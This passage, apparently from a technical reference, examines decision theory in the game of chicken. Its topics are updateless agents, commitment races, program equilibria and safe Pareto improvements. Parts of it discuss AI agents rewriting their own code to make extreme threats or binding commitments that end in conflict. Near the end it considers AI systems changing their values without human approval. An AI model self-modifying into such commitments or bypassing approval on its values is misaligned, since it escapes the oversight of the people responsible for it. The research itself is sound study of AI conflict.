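UDT 1.0 can fail to use the cards, because it chooses an action only for the card it has seen. Let r be the prior probability that the program goes straight as driver 2, whatever it does as driver 1. The copy that sees "driver 1" doesn't update on its card, so it values each action by the average result for the two drivers. Going straight is worth 2(1 − r) − 100r and swerving is worth 2r, so it goes straight only if r is below 1/52. The copy that sees "driver 2" applies the same test to the prior probability that driver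 1 goes straight. If the two probabilities are equal, both copies swerve when r is above 1/52, and both go straight and crash when it is below.

Dai found this fault in a similar problem without the crash. Two copies, numbered 1 and 2, each choose A or B, and they earn money only if their choices differ. His repair, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies. As McAllister sets out the algorithm, it begins with a calculation that doesn't use the input, and only then looks up an action for the input it has received. Both copies therefore do the same calculation and arrive at the same policy. With the cards there are four policies to compare:

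| Policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always swerve | 0 |
| Always go straight | −100 |
| Go straight only as driver 1 | +2 |
| Go straight only as driver 2 | +2 |

The last two tie, but identical programs break the tie in the same way.

UDT 1.0 would also work if it were given a prior in which driver 1 goes straight and driver 2 swerves. Each copy would then act accordingly, but only because whoever wrote the prior had already decided which driver should swerve.

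*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* finds the same fault in FDT. Two clones play a prisoner's dilemma after one learns that it is a guard and the other that it is an inmate. The guard's payoffs are always one point higher. The inmate gets 3 and the guard 4 if both cooperate, and they get −1 and 0 if both defect. A program can consistently do one thing as a guard and another as an inmate, so an FDT agent choosing an action for "guard" treats the inmate's action as independent of its own. Both clones therefore defect, although they would have committed to cooperating before they learned their roles. A commenter notes that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, and the author accepts that this version avoids the problem.

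### Copies that each expect to choose first

Identical programs can still crash if each has the wrong model of the other. Demski's *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* gives an example using asymptotic decision theory (ADT), a relative of UDT that solves the "agent simulates predictor" problem. An ADT agent tests each policy in a model of the game and adopts the one that scores best. In chicken, it ends up using a model where the opponent is another ADT agent that knows which policy it faces. When the agent tests "always go straight", the modeled opponent learns to swerve. Both real agents run this test, so both go straight and crash, because each thinks it moves first.

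Demski describes two other models that would prevent the crash. One puts the policy under test in both cars. In the other, the opponent always believes it is facing an ADT agent, whatever policy it really faces. All three models match reality if the policy under test is ADT itself, so the agent considers them equally accurate and picks the one that predicts the highest payoff. Demski suggests checking each model against the policy that the agent ends up choosing. In the main table, the faulty model predicts +1 for always going straight, but the real result is −10, so it would fail this check. He says he hasn't worked out much about how the repaired theory would behave.

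UDT doesn't select its model this way, but its prior can contain the same mistake if it represents another updateless driver as one who will respond.

### Different programs with different priors

Suppose two UDT drivers run different programs, and each has a prior in which nearly all opponents are best responders. Each goes straight whatever it sees, and they crash. Both may have been right about drivers in general, but neither met a best responder this time.

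We can work out how the presence of best responders affects the risk. Suppose they make up a share b of opponents, and the rest are updateless drivers with unrelated programs, a share h of whom go straight. A driver who can't tell which kind it is facing does equally well by going straight or swerving when

h = 0.1 + 0.2b/(1 − b).

With no best responders, updateless drivers go straight with probability h = 0.1, as in the mixed equilibrium. If half of all opponents are best responders, h rises to 0.3, and two updateless drivers who meet crash in 9 games out of 100 instead of 1. Best responders make going straight more rewarding by giving way, so their presence makes updateless drivers more dangerous to each other.

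The cards no longer guarantee coordination either. Suppose two UDT 1.1 programs play with the second table, and one goes straight only as driver 1 while the other goes straight only as driver 2. They crash in half their games and both swerve in the rest, for an average of −50. Using the cards is better than always swerving only if the other program has more than a 25/26 chance of breaking the tie the same way.

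In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski compares two UDT agents to people who must write down their decisions simultaneously, without peeking. An agent can coordinate with its own other selves this way because they all share one prior, but two separate agents might not share one. Demski says that people's beliefs often agree well enough in practice because they have all learned about the same world for a long time. But if everyone sets aside what they have learned and chooses from behind a veil of ignorance, they have no reason to construct the same veil.

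This leaves the problem of equilibrium selection, which is how players come to expect the same equilibrium when a game has several, as chicken does. A commenter on Demski's post argues that no single strategy is best, since the best way to play depends on which equilibrium the opponent is aiming for. Demski says that most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium have them learn by playing repeatedly, in reality or in imagination. UDT agents can't do this without some updating, though Demski thinks it might be enough for them to update on calculations and remain updateless about observations.

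Demski points out that, by the folk theorem, repeating a game can make a very large range of outcomes stable, including very bad ones. Even simple learning can fail in chicken. Suppose two identical CDT drivers start with the same beliefs, and each goes straight whenever its estimate of how often the other does so is below 0.1. They see the same history, so they always make the same move. In the long run they crash in a tenth of their games and average a payoff of −1. Each correctly learns that the other goes straight 10 percent of the time, but not that they both do so in the same games. If one had started with an estimate below 0.1 and the other above it, they would have settled immediately into an equilibrium where the driver with the lower estimate wins.

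The proof-based UDT drivers from earlier avoid crashing because they swerve unless they can prove that the opponent will. But Demski argues that even proofs can work like learning. His example is FairBot, a prisoner's dilemma program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will. In the level-by-level method used earlier for modal agents, FairBot cooperates until its opponent first defects, then always defects, like an unforgiving player in a repeated game.

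### Deciding whether to commit early

A driver might try to get ahead of an updateless opponent by committing even earlier. Suppose each driver can either commit to going straight before learning anything about the other, or wait. A driver who waits will swerve if the other has committed, and two drivers who wait settle for a draw.

| | Other driver waits | Other driver commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
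| **Commit** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The choice between committing and waiting has the same payoffs as the main table, with "commit" in place of "go straight". If two drivers who wait play the mixed equilibrium instead of settling for a draw, they each get −0.1 on average, and the game is still chicken. The drivers could try to decide in advance whether to commit early, but that decision has the same payoffs, and so does any decision before it.

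Demski says a UDT agent really wants the *option* of choosing first, since a policy can always include waiting for more information. That option can't hurt an agent acting alone, but with two agents, each wants the other to wait. Each would also like to know how the other will respond to every policy it might adopt. They can't both learn this by complete simulation, because a simulation of one driver would have to include that driver's simulation of the other, and so on forever.

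Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". He also notes that choosing a policy is more complicated than choosing an action, yet an agent that wants others to take its policy into account has less time to choose and must choose in a way they can predict.

### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem*, which Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2019, generalizes this beyond UDT. In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns of the other's commitment. Kokotajlo argues that agents he calls consequentialists, who choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past bad behavior created their current options, are both bullies and cowards. They threaten others when they expect it to work, and they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

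Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which agents learn of commitments, not to clock time. Each agent learns about the other on its own timeline and responds to the commitments it knows about at each point. Suppose Alice commits in January and Bob in March. If Bob commits without learning anything about Alice, her earlier date gives her no advantage. If Alice predicted Bob's commitment and took it into account before making her own, Bob effectively went first. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so Kokotajlo thinks consequentialists have a strong incentive to do it early.

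Updateless drivers would all benefit from learning more before they commit. This has been compared to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. Both gain if it continues for a long time, but each does better by ending it just before the other would.

Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early can push even sensible agents to make commitments that could end in disaster, before they become wise enough to see the danger. In his example, two artificial agents each think about the problem for a while and then rewrite themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

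The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard definitions of a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the players' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of the most they could have gained. The two agree in symmetric games but can differ in others. Suppose two players divide ten units of something that the first can always use and the second can use only up to five. The Nash solution gives each player five. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first player about 6.7 and the second about 3.3, which is two thirds of the maximum for each. If each player insists on the definition that favors them, they demand about 11.7 units in total, more than the ten available, even though both are following a respectable principle and neither thinks of themselves as the bully.

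Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that artificial agents may find it easier to make extreme commitments, since they can alter their own code, and to convince others that they mean them. They may also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to protect a reputation. He thinks commitment races might be a serious problem, but he isn't certain. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he says he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it.

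### Bargaining power against information

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that a more basic tradeoff lies behind these races. The more an agent's action depends on what it learns about another agent, the better it can respond, but the more the other agent can influence it. A driver who swerves on seeing a commitment never crashes into a committed opponent, but gives opponents a reason to commit. Ignoring commitments removes that reason, but leads to a crash when both drivers do it.

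The trade-off applies to thinking as well as observing. Even a rough guess about what the opponent will do is a crude simulation of the opponent. An agent might therefore commit after very little thought, in case further thought changes its action in a way the opponent could exploit.

Soto says that no rule for deciding which information to respond to works for every prior, so updateless agents with different priors may choose policies that clash. In chicken, though, different priors can also prevent a crash. By the earlier threshold, a UDT driver that can't randomize goes straight if it thinks fewer than 2/11 of opponents are immovable and the rest are best responders. If one driver's estimate is 5 percent and the other's is 25 percent, the first goes straight and the second swerves. If both estimates are 5 percent, they crash, so even drivers with identical priors are in danger when each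 is confident that the other will give way.

Soto also suggests that updateless agents may not last long, because they stake so much on their priors. If a crash permanently eliminated a driver, and 10 percent of opponents were immovable, a driver who always went straight would have a 35 percent chance of surviving ten games. But agents who always adapt might lose most of their resources to bullies, Soto points out, so he doesn't claim to know which kind would do better in the long run.

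### Would capable agents avoid the race?

In a comment on Soto's argument, Yudkowsky objects to portraying updateless agents as refusing to learn or being terrified of information. In his view, learning just means responding to new information as your past self would have wanted, so an updateless agent should never need to remain ignorant unless another agent specifically punishes it for knowing something. He thinks the punishing agent should lose by doing so.

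Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn whatever they like. He is concerned about whether they let their actions depend on what they learn, which they have to decide using a prior that may be poor. This seems right in chicken. A UDT driver can watch the other car throughout the game without risk of being bullied into swerving, because it has already decided how to respond to everything it might see. But if both drivers have decided to go straight whatever they see, they will still crash.

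Another commenter doubts that updateless agents can race at all, because each agent's program already determines its decision. Thinking only reveals that decision, so neither agent makes it "first". Soto replies that the agents don't know their own outputs in advance. Even though both programs are fixed, an agent has a reason to race if it thinks that going straight makes the other more likely to swerve, perhaps because the other is simulating it, but not if it thinks the two choices are independent.

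A more constructive reply is to design agents that no information can harm. Such an agent would never give anything up to avoid learning a fact, and would first try to agree on a joint policy good for both sides. If that failed, it would respond to a committed opponent by going straight just often enough to make the commitment unprofitable, as in the earlier scheme for random yielding. Soto thinks complete immunity would require complete updatelessness, which would leave the agent unable to correct errors in its prior. But he allows that particular agents may be able to learn most of what they need safely.

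Soto reads Yudkowsky as expecting superintelligent agents to be clever enough to reach outcomes where no agent could do better without another doing worse. Soto doubts this because the task gets harder as the agents get smarter. Getting better at Go helps you beat a fixed opponent, but not a copy of yourself. Likewise, smarter agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share. He puts the chance that most superintelligences will easily avoid commitment races at less than 50 percent.

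Kokotajlo is more hopeful, though he agrees that races pose a fundamental challenge. He suspects that no simple rule in the same family as CDT, EDT and UDT handles them well, and that a wise person with good tools might do better than any such rule. He suggests that an agent could refuse any action it recognizes as letting itself be exploited. It could also study bargaining in general while putting off detailed thought about what its opponents might commit to, and learn from the ideas of fairness that human cultures have used to settle disputes.

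He adds that an agent's incentive to commit depends on whom it expects to meet. Aggressive commitments are attractive against consequentialists but wasteful or dangerous against agents with such defenses.

One critic replies that the bullies might adopt rigid rules too. They might refuse to compromise for the same reason that their targets refuse to submit, and avoid learning anything that would change their minds. Kokotajlo accepts that refusing to submit protects an agent from exploitation but not from harm, so it is worthwhile only if few opponents are this rigid. He expects AIs to handle such conflicts better than people do, but agrees that AIs which defer to people would do no better. He still considers the problem one of his highest priorities.

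### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) An agent only has to commit before it simulates the other side and sees its commitment. Until then it can think as long as it likes, provided its reasoning doesn't become too long for others to simulate.

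According to the post, committing without looking is itself like playing chicken, but real bargaining usually offers something between swerving and going straight. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie, and each commits to a share without seeing the other's commitment. If both ask for 49 percent, they both get it. If both ask for 51 percent, each carries out a limited punishment it has also committed to. It destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent.

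The extra punishment discourages anyone from asking for 70 percent in the hope that the other side will give in. If an agent only destroyed the excess, the greedy side would still keep 49 percent when the gamble failed, so it would lose nothing by trying.

The punishment is mild only if the demands add up to slightly more than 100 percent. If both agents demand d percent and follow the same rule, each gets 200 − 3d percent. Each agent gets 35 percent if both demand 55, and 20 percent if both demand 60. If both demand about 67, they destroy the whole pie. According to the post, superintelligent agents would probably guess each other's demands well enough to avoid large overlaps.

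On April 13, 2025, the author reduced their confidence in the proposal to 75 percent after realizing that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately while deciding what to commit to. Three days later, they reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent that follows the proposal could add an exception and yield to an opponent that made itself unable to yield without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, because it avoids pointless conflict and can't encourage an opponent that didn't know about it. UDT also yields in the earlier calculations, since crashing into such a driver deters nobody. But if enough agents add the exception, the best strategy is to make an extreme commitment before finding out that they will yield, and the race to commit starts again.

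A commenter had made much the same argument as the earlier one for crashing, that refusing to yield punishes the decision to become immovable. The author now thinks this may better explain how races could end fairly, if simpler agents can anticipate part of a more complex agent's reasoning without simulating all of it. The author still defends one part of the original proposal, the limited punishment, as a way to stop a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

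## Can two committed drivers still avoid the crash?

Two updateless drivers who have both settled on going straight will crash unless their policies take each other into account. Researchers have suggested several ways to do this: checking the other driver's program, delaying when commitments become binding, correcting a prior that left something out, and agreeing to replace the crash with a less harmful outcome. The chicken programs and calculations below are this reference's own unless a source is named.

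### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player writes a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program. In the 1980s, McAfee and Howard each found one for the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in a 2026 interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that if one player submits this program, the other can do no better than submit it too.

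A similar program can play chicken. Suppose the cars are numbered 1 and 2, and both programs can see the same coin toss:

1. If the other program's code differs from this program's code, go straight.
2. If the codes match and the coin shows heads, go straight as driver 1 and swerve as driver 2.
3. If the codes match and the coin shows tails, swerve as driver 1 and go straight as driver 2.

Two drivers who submit this program never crash, and each wins half the time, for an average payoff of 0. A driver who submits anything else against it faces a car that goes straight, and gets −1 at best. With the main table's payoffs, the coin doesn't improve the average, because matching programs that both swerve would also get 0. In the earlier table, where a win is worth 5, the coin raises each driver's average from 0 to 2, as the numbered cards did.

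The program's weakness is that its first line requires an exact match. Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one copy would make the programs differ, as would writing "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Two programs that fail to match both defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken they crash. If the other driver's program matches with probability p and is otherwise a near copy that also goes straight, submitting the program has an average payoff of −10(1 − p). Always swerving gets −1 against either version, so submitting the program is better only when p is above 90 percent.

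A milder first line reduces the damage. As in the earlier scheme of yielding just often enough, the program only has to make other programs unprofitable, and it can do this by going straight slightly more than one time in eleven against code that doesn't match. An opponent that always goes straight then averages just below 0, and one that swerves averages about −0.09. Two near copies that fail to recognize each other crash only about once in 121 games and average −0.08.

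### Programs that simulate each other

A program could run its opponent to see how it behaves, instead of reading its text. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on without end, as LaVictoire and colleagues note. Proof-based programs avoid this regress, but they need opponents whose code is simple enough to prove things about.

In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a way to make simulation halt. Each program occasionally moves without looking at its opponent. A version for chicken could be:

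1. With probability 5 percent, swerve.
2. Otherwise, run the other program and make the same move as it does.

When two such programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations that ends, after 19 on average, with one that swerves without simulating its opponent. Every program in the chain copies that move, so both drivers swerve. This works even if the two programs are worded differently or use different probabilities. A driver who always goes straight against this program crashes 95 percent of the time. An opponent can gain by going straight very rarely, but always by less than a ten-thousandth of a point per game.

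A UDT driver that simulates a human makes its best reply to the simulated move, which is to give way. The program copies the move instead, and this discourages aggression. Copying also makes the program do terribly against an immovable driver, averaging about −9.6.

Programs that simulate each other also have trouble arranging for exactly one of them to swerve. Suppose each program goes straight 5 percent of the time without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates the other and plays the best reply. Whether it goes straight then depends on whether its chain of simulations has an even or odd length. Each program goes straight about 51 percent of the time, and their moves are independent because they run separate chains. They crash in 26 percent of their games and have an average payoff of −2.6. Oesterheld calls the exchange inside each program "complete fiction" when the programs don't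 share a source of randomness, because nothing like it happens between the real players.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The method works as follows:

1. Count how many numbers come before the first one below a small threshold, such as 0.05. Call this count T.
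2. If T is 0, move at once.
3. Otherwise, simulate every program, including this one, with the first number removed from the list, then with the first two removed, and so on up to T.
4. Choose a move in response to what the simulated programs did.

Removing numbers from the front of the list puts the simulated programs at earlier steps, so every simulation ends. The result is like a repeated game in which only the last round is real and no program can determine whether it is in that round.

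In chicken, each program could go straight if an earlier step shows the other driver going straight, and swerve otherwise. Two such programs always swerve. Against such a program, a driver who always goes straight wins only when there are no earlier steps, which happens in one game out of 20, and crashes in the rest.

The programs have to use the same list and nearly the same method. Oesterheld says they still halt if their thresholds differ slightly, but no longer behave like players in a repeated game. If each uses its own list, their chains are separate again. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs without shared randomness can't produce every equilibrium that programs comparing source code can.

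### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium", proved a folk theorem for program games in 2004. Programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least as much as they could get if the others did their best to punish them. Cooper and colleagues prove nearly the same result for their programs with shared randomness, but each player must get strictly more than that minimum.

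In chicken, the worst punishment a driver can inflict is to go straight, and the other driver can always swerve in response, which guarantees at least −1. With a shared random source, the programs could therefore let driver 1 win 99 games in 100, for average payoffs of +0.98 and −0.98. They could also make both drivers swerve in 91 percent of games and deliberately crash in the other 9 percent, for an average of −0.9 each. Neither driver could gain by submitting a different program, because the other driver's program would then go straight, leaving the driver who switched with at most −1.

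Oesterheld told Filan that he has very mixed feelings about folk theorems because many of the equilibria are bad, though game theorists often regard the theorems as good news. Filan added that the more equilibria there are, the less likely the players are to coordinate on one. The drivers therefore face the equilibrium selection problem again when they choose their programs. If one driver's program accepts only a fair coin flip and the other's accepts only winning two games in three, each program responds as if the other had cheated, and both drivers go straight.

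Oesterheld suggests two reasons for hope. First, with shared randomness, the possible payoffs form a continuous region instead of a few separate points, which may make it easier to coordinate on an outcome. Second, programs that have less information about each other may have fewer equilibria to choose from. He describes work in which each program is given only a measure of how similar the other is to it, and in some cases only good equilibria remain.

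A UDT driver choosing a policy has much the same problem as a person choosing a program to submit. Oesterheld doesn't think anyone has settled how choosing a program from outside the game relates to what the program itself should do.

### Commitments that bind after a delay

The boomerang protocol gives drivers time to notice that their commitments clash. It is named after a steering wheel that flies back to the driver who threw it, who can then catch it or let it go. Drivers register their commitments with a system that everyone trusts to record the time, such as a public blockchain or an international body. The main rules are:

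1. Every commitment has a waiting period of the same length, and becomes binding only when the period ends.
2. Before it ends, the driver submits a sealed decision to keep or cancel the commitment, and opens it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. A driver's decision can depend on another driver's only if the other's waiting period ends first.

Suppose the waiting period is one minute. Alice commits to going straight one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. In ordinary chicken they would crash. Here, Bob submits "cancel mine if Alice keeps hers", and Alice submits "keep". When they open their decisions, Bob's commitment is cancelled and he swerves, so Alice gets +1 and Bob gets −1.

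A further rule lets the drivers look for something better than this hasty result. A driver whose waiting period ends later may let the earlier driver's decision depend on theirs. In the protocol's example, winning is worth 10 points, swerving is worth −20 because the car ends up in a shrubbery, and crashing is worth −100. Bob offers to stop his car, declare publicly that Alice is the tougher driver, and give her one point if she cancels. Alice would then get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would get −1 instead of −20.

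The protocol doesn't force Bob to give way. He could submit "keep" regardless, hoping Alice will cancel. But his conditional decision does at least as well whatever she chooses. If she keeps her commitment, he gets −1 instead of −10, and if she cancels and swerves, he wins either way. Submitting "keep" regardless can therefore help him only by changing what Alice does, which the seal is meant to prevent.

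Sealing a decision hides it only from an opponent who can't predict it. If Alice has Bob's source code, she can work out what he will submit. An updateless Bob then has the usual reason to go straight even when he is second, since Alice may foresee this and cancel. Sealing therefore helps least when drivers are updateless and predictable, which is when they most need it. Drivers could also get around the seal by publicly announcing a decision and paying a trusted agent to submit it, or by making binding commitments elsewhere.

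The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes a similar problem with conditional commitments. Suppose each of two AIs could commit to demanding 60 percent of a resource unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. Each may reason that the other would exploit this exception by making a high demand, and so leave the exception out of its own commitment.

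### Correcting a prior that left something out

A UDT driver's prior may leave out immovable drivers because the driver has never thought of them. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what such a driver should do if it first thinks of them when it sees that the other car hasn't turned.

A closed-minded updateless agent keeps its original policy. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now, and then follows the policy that is best under that prior.

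The open-minded driver decides based only on how common it should have expected immovable drivers to be, and ignores the fact that this particular car stayed on course. A driver that updated on that fact would swerve. If the open-minded driver should have expected 5 percent of drivers to be immovable, it still goes straight and crashes, because 5 percent is below the threshold of 2/11 from the main table. At 25 percent, it swerves. Macé and colleagues use the same crash payoff but count a win as 0 instead of 1, which gives a threshold of 1/10.

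If 25 percent of opponents really are immovable, an open-minded driver whose corrected prior reflects this averages −1, compared with −1.75 for a closed-minded driver. But a best responder can predict that the open-minded driver will swerve after seeing a car stay on course, so it goes straight to make the driver think of immovable opponents and give way. The driver would have beaten this best responder if it had never thought of immovable opponents.

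Macé and colleagues show that no updateless agent can both always avoid this kind of exploitation and always follow the policy that is best by its corrected prior. They define a second version of open-mindedness, in which the agent refuses to revise its policy when doing so would let others exploit it. In their game of chicken, a driver of this kind goes straight every time, like the closed-minded driver. They prefer the first version, which can be exploited. They argue that a driver that accepts its new prior should also accept the policy the prior recommends, including losses to opponents who take advantage.

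How much the driver loses depends on how it assigns probabilities to possibilities it has only just thought of, which the definition doesn't specify. Macé and colleagues mention the principle of indifference, though they call it unrealistic. It would give immovable drivers and best responders a probability of one half each, so the driver would swerve. If only 5 percent of opponents were immovable, swerving would average −1, while going straight would average +0.45. Another proposal, reverse Bayesianism, requires the driver to preserve the relative probabilities of the possibilities it already knew about, but doesn't determine how much probability the new one should get.

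Open-mindedness could prevent a crash between two updateless drivers if both can still turn after seeing that the other hasn't. Suppose neither driver's prior included drivers who never give way, and both corrected priors put the share of such drivers above the threshold. If both drivers are open-minded, they swerve and get 0. If only one is, the closed-minded driver wins, and if neither is, they crash. Choosing whether to be open-minded is therefore also a game of chicken, with staying closed-minded equivalent to going straight.

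Macé and colleagues expect that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to make itself closed-minded, for example if other agents find a fixed policy easier to simulate. They don't address logical updatelessness, so their proposal doesn't cover a driver who mistakenly left out the result of a calculation.

### Making the crash cheaper without making drivers bolder

Two drivers could agree to toss a coin for who swerves, but neither will see this as an improvement if each expects to win without the coin, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives a similar example, in which someone must decide whether Alice and Bob should play chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play.

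A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that makes them all better off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The agents don't have to agree on what would have happened without the change, or on what would be fair.

Padding the cars makes a crash less harmful, but it can leave both drivers worse off by encouraging them to go straight. If padding raises the payoff for a crash from −10 to −5, the threshold for going straight rises from 0.1 to 0.2. In the mixed equilibrium, drivers then go straight twice as often and crash four times as often, and each driver's average payoff falls from −0.1 to −0.2.

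Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by replacing the game with one that has the same strategic structure. In their example, driver 2 has a third option, "concede", which gives driver 1 a payoff of 8 and driver 2 a payoff of 0. Driver 2 always does better by swerving, so conceding normally plays no part in the game. Before playing, the drivers bind themselves to write "straight" or "swerve" on slips of paper, reveal the slips together, and then do what this table says:

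| Driver 1, driver 2 | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Straight, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays 4 |

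Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which choice is best. In both games, a driver should choose "straight" if the other driver is less than 1/6 likely to do so. The drivers therefore have no reason to become bolder, and whatever they choose, neither is worse off than before.

The argument relies on the assumption that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally, for games that remain after the players have removed any option that is always worse than another. The assumption seems reasonable for drivers who look only at the payoffs, but less so for drivers influenced by habit or by the options' names.

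### Why ordinary chicken is harder to improve

The example works because conceding creates extra value for the drivers to share, which it doesn't do in the main table. There, when one driver wins, the payoffs are +1 and −1, which add up to 0, and no outcome has a higher total. Any change that helped the loser would hurt the winner, so both winning outcomes have to stay as they are. The only rule of the permitted kind that keeps a driver's +1 at +1 and their −1 at −1 is to multiply by one and add nothing, which also leaves the crash at −10.

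Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove a general version of this for two-player games in which the players can also destroy some of their own payoffs. Once the options that are always worse are removed, an improvement that preserves the game's structure exists in only two cases. In the first, every outcome leaves room to make one player better off without hurting the other. In the second, exactly one pair of payoffs leaves no such room, that pair gives one player their highest possible payoff, and that player's payoff varies across outcomes. Ordinary chicken fits neither case because it has at least two pairs that leave no such room, one for each winner.

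They show that bringing in an outside party can get around the limit in almost any game in which the players' payoffs don't always have the same total. In chicken, the drivers could again write their choices on slips. If both wrote "straight", they would both swerve, but each would pay the outsider 10. In return, the outsider would pay each of them 0.1 before the game.

If both drivers write "straight", the result is still as bad for them as a crash, so their incentives stay the same, but nobody is hurt. Each driver's payoff rises by 0.1 in every outcome. If they play the mixed equilibrium, the outsider collects 20 points in one game out of 100, which on average equals the 0.2 it has paid per game. The drivers now average 0 instead of −0.1, the same as if both always swerved in the original game.

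The drivers must be able to pay in something worth as much to them as avoiding a crash. The outsider must also trust them, because drivers who secretly agree never to write "straight" together can keep its money without giving anything in return. A suspicious outsider would pay less, but any positive price still leaves the drivers better off.

### Renegotiating the crash

The drivers can also keep their original policies and add a clause for the case where those policies conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this renegotiation. A renegotiating program makes the demands it would have made anyway. If the demands are incompatible and the other program also renegotiates, each proposes a less harmful outcome, and they adopt it if their proposals match.

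*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, summarizes what the paper proves. Under certain conditions, each agent prefers to join the same agreement, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. In chicken, giving in is worth −1, so two drivers who would have crashed for −10 each could get −1 each instead, for example by both stopping and paying a small fine.

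This helps a lot if the drivers were going to crash anyway. But suppose they know about the clause when they choose their moves. Against a driver who goes straight, both moves are now worth −1. Against one who swerves, going straight is worth +1 and swerving is worth 0. Going straight is never worse, so both drivers may do it every time. The clause would then leave two drivers who would otherwise have swerved with −1 each instead of 0.

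The clause therefore must not change the drivers' demands, and the agenda defines this in two ways. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the agreement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't join.

Suppose a driver goes straight against everyone, but only because it expects most opponents to accept the clause. It meets the first condition because it treats participants and non-participants alike, but it fails the second because it would have swerved if it had known its opponent wouldn't join. When it meets a driver who hasn't joined, they have a real crash that wouldn't have happened without the agreement. Researchers haven't settled whether agents need to insist on the second condition.

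### What else can go wrong

Opponents who refuse to join may also drive more aggressively against those who have joined. The 2024 result rules this out with an assumption about the agents' beliefs. The justification is that an agent offers the less harmful outcome only to opponents who don't bargain harder because of it, so opponents who did would lose the benefit. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that opponents might respond to something cruder, such as whether an agent renegotiates at all. It also says that one of the paper's algorithms needs changing because it offers the less harmful outcome unconditionally, which lets opponents exploit it.

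The result also assumes that the agents commit independently of each other, and that each can check how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. The first assumption excludes a driver who throws out the steering wheel in front of the other. The Center says its unpublished work suggests that the main argument may not need this assumption, but it hasn't yet checked this precisely. The second assumption is hard to meet even for programs with published source code, because a driver has to verify what its opponent would have done if there had been no agreement. A UDT driver faced the same kind of question when it had to tell a clever human from a rock.

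The drivers can also disagree about the replacement. One might propose that both pay a fine, while the other proposes a coin toss for who wins. If both insist, they crash. Offering a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one can help. The 2024 paper uses such sets to find an agreement, as long as no outcome in the set leaves the other driver better off than giving in completely would.

Early commitments might make all of this impossible. The Center expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any special effort, but worries that they or their developers might rule them out by mistake. For example, developers who forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval may prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when it can't reach anyone to ask. A surrogate goal is a new goal that an agent gives its successor for others to threaten in place of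 the original one.

A driver in chicken risks a crash if its policy is to go straight with no exception for an opponent who offers to renegotiate. A UDT driver would include this exception if its prior favored doing so, but it can't if it fixed its policy before it had thought of renegotiating. It could then renegotiate only if it were open-minded enough to reconsider its policy.
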